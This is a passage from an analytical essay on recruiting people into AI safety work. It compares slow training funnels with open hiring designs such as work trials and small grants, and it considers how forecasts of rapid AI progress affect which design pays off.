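Introductions, references and events can all become ways for people in the field to help their friends. Even an open grant scheme can favor insiders. BlueDot is more likely to give Rapid Grants to its own students and alumni or active members of the AI safety community. It has a good reason, because it knows more about them, but the manager who most needs a small grant to test the field may be someone BlueDot has never met.

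Programmes can limit the advantage of having contacts in the field and still use what they learn from those contacts. They could reserve half of their event places for people who don't know anyone there, and mark work tests before anyone reads the references. They could also publish the share of grants and jobs that go to people with no earlier connection to the field. If that share stays near zero over several rounds, having a connection is in effect an unstated first stage of the funnel.

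Shared assessments are arguably the fairest option, but only if the test itself is fair. A question about recent arguments on AI safety forums would still give insiders the same advantage. Former government employees have been told that they are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety, and testing how they handle an emergency would be a better way to find out whether that is true.

### If AI research speeds up

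Support that takes years to produce results may come too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its AI forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

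Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much AI-driven acceleration by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Forecasts that change this much in one quarter could change again, but a planner who ignores them is relying on them being wrong.

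Suppose one scheme produces 10 hires in six months and another produces 30 in three years. If the early hires are certain to be useful, the slow scheme has the higher expected number of useful hires only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that people who start in three years will still be able to contribute. Counting the extra years the early hires work would favour the quick scheme further.

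The objection weakens the case for long funnels as much as for open designs. A first-year student who joins a university group, takes a course, wins a fellowship and finds a job after graduating will start work around 2030. A security engineer who does a paid trial in January could be working by March. Small grants are also quick, since BlueDot decides within days or weeks. Among the designs here, the objection most weakens those that rely on people coming back years later.

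Some slow investments would still make sense if governments slowed AI down, because people recruited over several years would then arrive in time. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown in their forecast, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Negotiating and enforcing such an agreement would also require people who already know how governments work, which is another reason to make direct entry easier for experienced officials now.

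### Which jobs suit which design

The choice depends mainly on how many people apply, how similar their backgrounds are, and whether a newcomer needs to learn the field before being useful. The table shows how these factors apply to the main kinds of job.

| Job or career stage | Better design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students and first research jobs | Funnel | Many applicants with similar training; courses can teach the basics |
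| Experienced security, legal or finance staff | Open | The skill takes years to learn elsewhere, and a work trial can show it |
| Managers and research supervisors | Open | Few candidates, and references from past staff are more informative than a course |
| Operations staff who need to know the field well | Both | A short course supplies the context, and a trial shows judgement |
| Policy and governance | Both | Graduates need placements in government, while former officials mostly need technical background |
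| Founders and fieldbuilders | Open | People start from many places, and a small grant tests an idea quickly |

The pipeline overview argues that operations staff who run projects and events need to know the field's people and goals, while lawyers and accountants mostly need professional expertise. It concludes that the first kind is harder to hire. A funnel into operations would be useful if it taught newcomers about the field's people and goals in weeks, but not if it made a hospital manager start her career over.

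Current programmes don't match these needs well. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that only about 300 people will finish AI safety fellowships for non-research work in 2026, roughly a seventh of the number finishing research fellowships. It also describes a policy fellowship at the research organisation IAPS that drew thousands of applications in one round, while a job helping to run that fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. Advertising the job to people who already run training programmes in other fields, and offering the best of them a paid trial, might have filled it, whereas adding fellowship places would not have.

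Neither kind of design helps much with jobs that put safety research into a company's products. In interviews with MATS, employers said that AI companies fill many of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. An outsider's best route may be to take an ordinary engineering job at the company and later transfer into one of these jobs. A recruiter for AI safety would record that person as a loss until they transferred.
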